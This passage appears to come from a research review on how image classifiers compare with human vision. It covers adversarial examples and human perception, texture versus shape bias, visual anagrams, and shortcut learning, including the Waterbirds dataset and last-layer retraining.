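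The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same design, aligned perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over flipped ones. The attacks misled Elsayed and colleagues' two test networks, which were not used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time. Some of the effect on people may also arise because the perturbations hide features of the original image. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for cats and dogs, people still misclassified 13.5% of images with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones.

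### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked people to guess what label a machine had given a picture. Many of the pictures were *fooling images*, patterns that look meaningless to people but a network confidently labels as a familiar object. When offered the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance with altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects. When there were 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

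That last figure is a poor measure of how much people agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on most of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternatives to the network's label. For a bright orange curve that a network called "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain such a curve.

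| Task with fooling images | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, random alternative | 74% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| Four labels, alternatives with similar visible features | 28.5% | 25% |

People seem to have used colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new images that looked like television static, people's agreement with the networks fell to chance. Images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label were no easier for people to decipher.

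Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss the faintest perturbations because of the limits of their eyes, in which case missing them would not be evidence about their concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as an unusual colour or pose. Zhou and Firestone also observe that a snakeskin shoe looks *like* a snake without looking as if it *is* one. Neither a network with a fixed list of labels nor a person forced to choose a label can express this distinction, so people who agree with a network's label may only be judging that the image resembles the labelled object.

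### Small changes with unlimited viewing time

The main experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues avoid most of these problems. Participants saw two nearly identical pictures side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 people, both pictures came from the same photograph, for example of an omelette, but one was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions, so picking that way could not produce the result.

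In this experiment, people tended to choose the same pictures as the networks. Averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels, they chose the picture the attack favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a change of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The perturbation thus influenced them mainly when the visible content of the pictures gave no reason to prefer either one.

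Perturbations from two very different kinds of network had this effect. One was a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the picture, somewhat as early visual areas of the brain do. The other used self-attention, which relates distant patches to each other and has no such biological model. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the overlap to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. In a direct comparison, people judged pictures perturbed using the self-attention network to be more like the target class. Those perturbations followed edges more closely, which fits the earlier evidence that some non-robust features are fragments of visible ones.

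### Attacks guided by robust networks

The effects on people are much larger when the attacked network has been adversarially trained. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Perturbations from a standard network barely affected their answers. With perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people failed to choose the original category.

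These changes had a Euclidean length of 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, that is about 20 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value. People tolerate random noise of this size, so the direction of the change mattered. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so an attack on it has to alter something else, often something people use too. Misleading people as often as a robust network still took a change about twice as large.

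Recordings from a monkey's brain show a similar divide between standard and robust networks. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects. Over six days they fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to design perturbations, and refitted it to the new responses. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robustly trained ones. Their true sensitivity could be higher, since the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the brain. Arbitrary pictures, changed by a perturbation of length 10, drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the natural categories that drove them most strongly.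 Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey took the pictures to be, and recognition draws on many neurons at once, so it could be robust even if individual sites are not. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) likewise reports that, among models fitted to human brain scans, those based on robust networks match the brain more closely.

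A network can share some sensitive directions with people and still categorize pictures differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently put in different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks tested matched people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

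The design guarantees average agreement near 50%, because when two networks disagree over two options, any person's answer matches exactly one of them. None of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the rest, which is more informative than the average. Seventeen other robust networks offer a fairer comparison because they had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

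### The human ceiling on robustness tests

If small changes can alter what people see, the original labels of some attacked pictures are no longer correct. Robustness benchmarks still count any departure from those labels as an error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The best network in the study classified 73.7% of attacked pictures correctly. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 pictures that the network had got wrong. If people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%.

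Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because at most one of the four raters gave the original label, and none gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers also fitted a curve to many training runs and predicted from it that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

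The human figure is rough because it comes from only three people, all members of the research team. It also does not measure how people would cope with an attack designed against them, since this attack targeted the network. But it does show that 100% is the wrong goal. To score 100%, a network would have to answer "horse" for some pictures in which people see a different animal, which would make it less like a person.

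Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Even a corrected benchmark would measure only how stable a network's labels are near ordinary photographs, and the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested had been chosen for scoring well on that.

### Real features, artifacts and noise

None of this settles whether a network is wrong to use a pattern that people barely register. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have framed the question too narrowly, as a choice between signal and noise. Some patterns are artifacts, which carry useful information but whose form depends partly on the process that records or analyses the scene. A lens flare, for example, helps to locate a light source, though no object in the scene has the flare's shape.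 Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The migraine's jagged shimmer was a perfect sign of being there on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

A pattern is not an artifact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most humans, and these contrasts may matter when they choose a mate. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in *Star Trek*, so they were not artifacts in that film.

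Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning and suggests three ways to build one. Researchers can trace which design choices produce which patterns, check whether a pattern recurs under very different methods, and test whether acting on it has the predicted effects. The existing evidence on recurrence is mixed. Nakkiran's bugs clearly fail this check. Ilyas and colleagues' patterns recur across network designs, but Li and colleagues' transfer tests indicate that they recur much less across training objectives, which suggests that they are artifacts of training on labels. However, Veerabadran and colleagues found that human vision, which works very differently from any of these networks, responds slightly to some of the same patterns.

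The third test works poorly for photographs, because changing pixels never changes the animal, whether the pixels show whiskers or a faint pattern. It works better in other sciences, such as Buckner's example of protein folding, where networks may rely on complex patterns spread along a whole chain of amino acids. If chemists could use such a pattern to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artifact.

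### Green, grue and cats

Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is *grue* if it is green before some future time t, or blue after t. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements make different predictions about emeralds after t. Examining more emeralds before t cannot show which is true. One also cannot reject "grue" for being a compound of other terms, because "green" can be defined as grue before t and *bleen* afterwards, where bleen means blue before t and green afterwards. Goodman concluded that people project "green" onto new cases because it is entrenched in their practice. W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this gives people some reason to trust their own sense of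 similarity, but does not show that other ways of grouping things would predict any worse.

A classifier's training labels also fit two rules, one based on the look of a cat and the other on the faint patterns that occur with it in ordinary photographs. Both rules will give the same labels to more photographs of this kind, but they give different labels to an adversarial example, much as the two statements about emeralds make different predictions after t. The colour of the emeralds after t will refute one of the statements, whereas an altered picture refutes neither rule until someone says what its correct label is.

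One way to decide whether a label is an error is by the picture's origin. A photograph of a cat altered by 2 brightness levels still came from a camera pointed at a cat, so the label "dog" is wrong. This test works for most attacks, but not for fooling images, which never depicted anything. In Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, origin can conflict with appearance, because an altered photograph of a dog may look to most people like some other animal.

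A better reply to Buckner is that people use labels to coordinate. One person asks for pictures of cats, another supplies them, and either can look to see whether the request was met. This works only if the concept tracks something the other person can check. A network that sorts by a hidden pattern will meet the request as long as the pattern accompanies cats. When it doesn't, the person can see that the answer is unacceptable but can't tell what the network sorted by or how to correct it. By this reasoning, the label "dog" on a picture that looks like a cat is an error even if the pattern is real, because the engineers trained the network to apply a word whose use other people must be able to check.

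Communication needs some check that does not depend on the system in question. People can use instruments for this, as doctors do when they identify bacteria through microscopes, and an instrument could also reveal the contrasts in a bird's plumage. For faint patterns in photographs, the main check so far has been other networks trained on similar labels, and an attacker can often mislead those with the same perturbation. In protein folding, by contrast, laboratory experiments can test a prediction whether or not anyone understands the pattern behind it. Buckner's case for relying on features that people cannot grasp is therefore much stronger for protein folding than for the everyday word "cat".

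## Texture and shape: the cue-conflict test and its critics

People can see elephant skin, unlike the faint pixel patterns in most adversarial examples. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant therefore weighs visible evidence differently from people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such pictures to settle a dispute about convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Many researchers thought that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But other work had shown that networks can recognize objects even after their shapes have been scrambled. A *BagNet*, which adds up evidence from small patches and cannot relate distant ones, also does well on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

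### Setting shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was usually its skin or fur, and the texture for a manufactured object was often many similar objects side by side, such as bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks labelled correctly.

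They merged these pictures by *style transfer*, which uses a trained network to record which features occur where in the object picture, and which features tend to occur together, regardless of place, in the texture picture. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until they fit both records. They made five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and left 80 out of the analysis because their shape and texture belonged to the same category.

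Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. A model's *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ counts the answers that match the shape and nₜ those that match the texture. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design, on the 1,200 conflicting pictures. It gave the shape label for about 140 and the texture label for about 581, so its shape bias was 140/721, or about 19%. The other 479 answers matched neither cue, and the formula ignores them.

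In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

They then tested whether the convolutional design caused the texture bias. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, though not blur. On ordinary photographs, the correct label was among its five highest-scoring answers 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on the originals. The design can therefore learn to use shape, regardless of what the original network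 had learned.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues looked for the source of the preference for texture in the training data, the training objective and the architecture. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so neither architecture prevents a network from learning shape.

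The largest effect came from *data augmentation*, which means altering training pictures at random. Engineers usually crop a random region, sometimes only 8% of the picture, and enlarge it. Such a crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The shape bias reached 62.2% with random crops covering at least 64% of the picture, strong colour distortion, blur and noise, and longer training, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. A preference for texture may therefore have helped the networks with the task they were trained on.

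The objective and the architecture had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, by contrastive learning, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained with labels. But training with labels and the same augmentation produced 40.4%, so the augmentation seems to explain the difference. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 hardly changed the shape bias (20.2%, compared with 23.2%).

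Hermann and colleagues also trained linear probes on the internal activity of networks that preferred texture. A probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional stage identified the shape category of cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing among the 16 categories. In AlexNet, shape was easier to read out than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Accuracy for shape fell in the later layers of both networks. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may therefore carry information about the cat's shape that it largely discards before the output, which looks more like a limit on performance than a missing ability. However, a probe uses anything that predicts the shape category, so it could be relying on a fragment such as an ear rather than the whole outline.

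### Problems with the pictures and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the original experiment. First, the textures also contain colour and pieces of shape. In a picture that combines the shape of a boat with a texture of chairs, the answer "chair" could be based on the form of a chair leg. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background, which gives a network that adds up local evidence more evidence for the texture category. Third, the icons on the response screen showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged undecided participants towards shape.

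Good evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on a version of the pictures with no texture outside the object. Shape bias rose substantially, about as much as it had with training on stylized pictures. The complaint about icons is harder to judge because the people Geirhos and colleagues told to choose textures saw the same icons.

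People may also have chosen shape because they couldn't tell what the textures were. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original pictures. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement with each other was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can hardly prefer a texture they don't recognize, so the human score of 95.9% partly reflects how the pictures were made.

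The formula also doesn't account for overall accuracy. A model that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognizing textures. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape bias rose.

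Scoring only the 16 test categories also distorts the result. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", the test records "cat", since rabbits are not among the 16. Kim and colleagues found that when all 1,000 labels counted, CNNs identified the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21% on average, a shape bias of 16%. When only the test categories counted, the averages were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%. Restricting the categories therefore makes the networks look more like people, while the texture in the background has the opposite effect.

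### Removing one cue at a time

To find out which cues networks need in ordinary pictures, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt *global shape*, the overall layout of an object, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted *local shape*, the form of its parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they converted the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

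| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

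ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, a vision transformer uses self-attention instead of convolution, and CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more when local shape was removed than when texture was removed. Modern training more than doubled its score on the 6 × 6 grid without changing the architecture, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, performed poorly despite modern training.

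The methods weaken texture and shape by different amounts, so the comparison between the two cues is uneven. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. The 80% in the table is therefore the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when the images still had about half their texture, and accuracy might have dropped much further with no texture at all.

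The result for shuffled pictures is more informative because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues drew similar lines over unshuffled pictures and showed that the artificial lines between squares explain part of the loss. With a 4 × 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 81% with lines only and 55% with shuffled squares. With an 8 × 8 grid, it scored 54% and 7%. The network evidently needed pieces of the object larger than the squares of the finer grids, although it could do without most of the overall arrangement.

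Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, make the best case that texture also matters in ordinary photographs. They showed networks a large set of texture pictures and recorded the object class each network assigned, such as "window screen" for a grid. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of these pictures with nearly complete confidence, so texture alone can produce a confident classification. They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet test photograph and found that networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate when a photograph had the most common texture for its class.

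But the textures were assigned by comparing the network's output for each photograph with its typical outputs for texture pictures. If a network mistakes a cat for a window screen, this method will tend to label the photograph "grid" whether or not it contains a grid. The method itself therefore creates some of the link between unusual textures and errors. Ten graduate students, choosing among four textures, picked the assigned one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

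The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images. Fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above, and doctors use colour to interpret stained tissue. Neither result suggests that convolutional networks inherently favour one kind of cue.

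### Scoring each cue separately

To replace the cue-conflict test, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as cheetah. The shape pictures show white contours on black. The texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object, with no outline. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

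A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/rᵢ over all pictures of that cue, where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label among all the network's answers to picture i. A correct label ranked second scores 1/2. The network's shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of its shape and texture sensitivities, so the preference can be reported with the two scores used to calculate it.

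On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the original pictures. Adversarial training raised shape bias on the original test but did not make networks more sensitive to either cue on REFINED-BIAS. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, which suggests that a network can become more sensitive to one cue without becoming less sensitive to the other.

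The near-even preference still doesn't measure how much ResNet-50 uses each cue in a typical photograph, since Kim and colleagues chose categories with one distinctive cue. They also validated the benchmark by checking that training methods meant to promote shape raised shape preference, which assumes that the methods work. One of them was training on stylized pictures, and visual anagrams give reason to doubt that it teaches a network about whole shapes.

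### The same pieces in a different order

A visual anagram is a set of picture pieces that show one object in one order and a different object in another. Doshi and colleagues made anagrams of 16 squares with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. At each step, they calculated how to make the picture more like, say, a wolf and how to make it more like an elephant when its squares were rearranged, then combined the two changes.

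They made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which a model identifies both animals. A model that goes only by which pieces are present must give both arrangements the same answer, so it can never get a pair right. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. Some of the 86 models scored as follows:

| Model | Training | Configural Shape Score |
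|---|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | Labels, small patches only | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Pictures with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 77.8% |

The best models scored almost as high as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. The label-trained vision transformer and SigLIP have very similar architectures and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the arrangement of parts. The BagNets' low scores suggest that models cannot solve the anagrams from the seams where pieces meet.

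Adversarial training and training on stylized images both raised shape bias in the original cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images often based its answers on small areas of the image. Removing useful texture had apparently led it to use other local evidence.

Doshi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the high scores. When they stopped patches in the middle layers of DINOv2 from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. When they blocked only the exchange between nearby patches, it hardly changed. They also found that ResNet-50 represented two pictures made of the same pieces as more alike than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In its later layers, EVA-CLIP represented pictures of the same animal as more alike,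 and sharing pieces no longer mattered. By this measure, EVA-CLIP's grouping of the pictures is closer to the way people group animals.

The anagrams look like paintings, which are probably more common in the large web collections used to train SigLIP and EVA-CLIP than in ImageNet, so familiarity with paintings may explain some of the gap between these models and ResNet-50. It would not explain why DINOv2's score depends heavily on connections between distant patches.

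### Local parts and whole shapes

These experiments measure three different things. The cue-conflict test measures *preference*, which cue a system follows when two disagree. Weakening a cue in ordinary photographs measures *reliance*, the resulting loss of accuracy. The anagrams measure *sensitivity to configuration*, whether a model can use the arrangement of parts. A system can score high on one measure and low on another. The stylized ResNet-50 strongly prefers shape but uses arrangement poorly. People prefer shape and can presumably use arrangement, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when a 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted the arrangement, because they could still recognize the parts.

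Older networks trained on ImageNet labels seem to rely heavily on local parts, such as fur, an ear or a paw, and to make little use of how those parts fit together. This fits the evidence better than the slogan that networks see texture and people see shape, which is wrong about both. ResNet-50 failed on pictures that kept their texture but lost their local shape, and people did well on pictures with no intact outline.

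This claim partly supports the third premise of the argument for alien concepts, since the shuffled photographs show what a network needs to recognize ordinary objects. It gives less support to the conclusion. A network that recognizes a cat by its ears, eyes and fur uses evidence that people use too, but it may still recognize a cat when those parts are in an arrangement no cat could have. Its classifications should therefore differ from people's in predictable cases, such as when parts of one animal form the outline of another. CLIP's results on the shuffled photographs and SigLIP's on the anagrams suggest that this weakness comes from particular training methods and is not general to neural networks.

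## Spurious correlations and what a network knows besides its shortcut

Shuffled photographs and visual anagrams test how a network uses the object itself. But a photograph of a cow usually shows grass too, so a network that has learned to detect grass will label most such photographs correctly. Researchers call the link between grass and the label a *spurious correlation*, because it holds in the training data even though standing on grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

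### Shortcuts and intended rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but could only guess once position no longer predicted shape. It had learned to use position, though the training pictures also fit a rule based on shape and, because the moons were smaller, one based on counting white pixels. Most people expect the network to use shape, but Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

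A feature is a shortcut only relative to a rule that somebody intended, whereas a non-robust feature is defined by how easily a small change to the input reverses it. A pasture in the background can be a shortcut, but changing each pixel slightly can't turn it into a beach. Texture bias describes which cue a network follows when texture and shape conflict. Relying on texture is a shortcut if the engineers wanted the network to use shape, but in satellite pictures of farmland they may have wanted it to use texture.

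Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. Students who learn a textbook by rote can likewise do well in a multiple-choice exam.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, and "cow" may have been the sixth label. The main experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras fixed at 20 places in the American Southwest. A network mislabelled 19% of pictures from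 places it had trained on and 41% from new places in the same region. With the pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates were 8% and 20%. Cropping cut the error rate at new places by about half, so the surroundings evidently mattered, but that rate was still more than twice the rate at old places. Lighting, camera angle and the background left inside the crop could all contribute to the remaining gap.

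### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created a controlled version of the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, called Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test set, half of each kind appear on each background.

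Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report accuracy for each of the four groups after ordinary training. Researchers usually weight these figures by the size of each group in the training set:

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Test accuracy | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.6% | 72.6 |
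| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 86.5% | 3.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.9% | 0.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.5% | 21.3 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | | 98.1 |

The network gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong, even though its average accuracy is 98.1%. If it got all of them wrong, the average would still be 97.2%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% while getting every image in the two mismatched groups wrong. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the network does worst.

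Sagawa and colleagues' own network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on its worst group, waterbirds on land. It had labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorized many of those 56 instead of learning from them that the background was irrelevant.

### Why training favours the easy cue

The bird and the background both predict the label, but the bird predicts it better, so a purely statistical learner would give it more weight. Neural networks often don't, partly because of *simplicity bias*, a tendency to rely on whichever feature needs the simplest rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial data with one simple predictive feature and several complex ones. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled but didn't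 change when all the complex ones were.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Its *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, each example has a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, whose signs point to one of two classes. The network sees only the mixture

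x = α_c·w_c·z_c + α_s·w_s·z_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and α_c and α_s set how strongly each value shows up. The core value always indicated the right class 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the shortcut did so, and how much stronger it was.

When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the stronger one. When the difference in strength was large enough, they did so even if the stronger cue was less predictive. For example, they relied too heavily on a cue that was right 85% of the time when it was 64 times as strong as the cue that was right 90% of the time. The measure subtracts a statistically optimal classifier's reliance, leaving only the excess. This excess was small in linear models and larger in deeper networks, and one hidden layer with a nonlinear response was enough to produce it.

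When the class determined the colours of a circle and a square in an image, a ResNet-18 also tended to rely on the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. On the Waterbirds dataset, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and made the background more predictive. Accuracy on pictures where the bird and background were mismatched fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. It recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took the colour out of the background. Backgrounds may become shortcuts partly because they fill most of the picture.

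The two properties are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. It also identifies another shortcut in Waterbirds, where most of the birds are landbirds. Always answering "landbird" would be correct for 77% of the training pictures. That would help explain why waterbirds on land are the worst group, since both the background and the class imbalance favour the wrong answer.

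### Retraining the last layer

A network that labels a gull in a forest "landbird" might have learned nothing about gulls, or it might detect the gull but give the forest too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to distinguish these cases by retraining only the network's last layer.

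The last layer of a classifier takes the features computed by the earlier layers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive total means "waterbird". With weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the network wrongly classifies it as a landbird. If the second weight drops to 0.2, the same features give a score of 0.8, and the network classifies the bird correctly.

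Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then froze everything except the last layer. They replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small set of held-out pictures, with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Weighted average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps when test pictures resemble the training set.

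Retraining invites an objection, since the new layer might exploit information that the original network never used. Another of their tests avoids this by leaving every weight alone. They trained networks with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then showed them birds on plain grey:

| Match between bird and background in training | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
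|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

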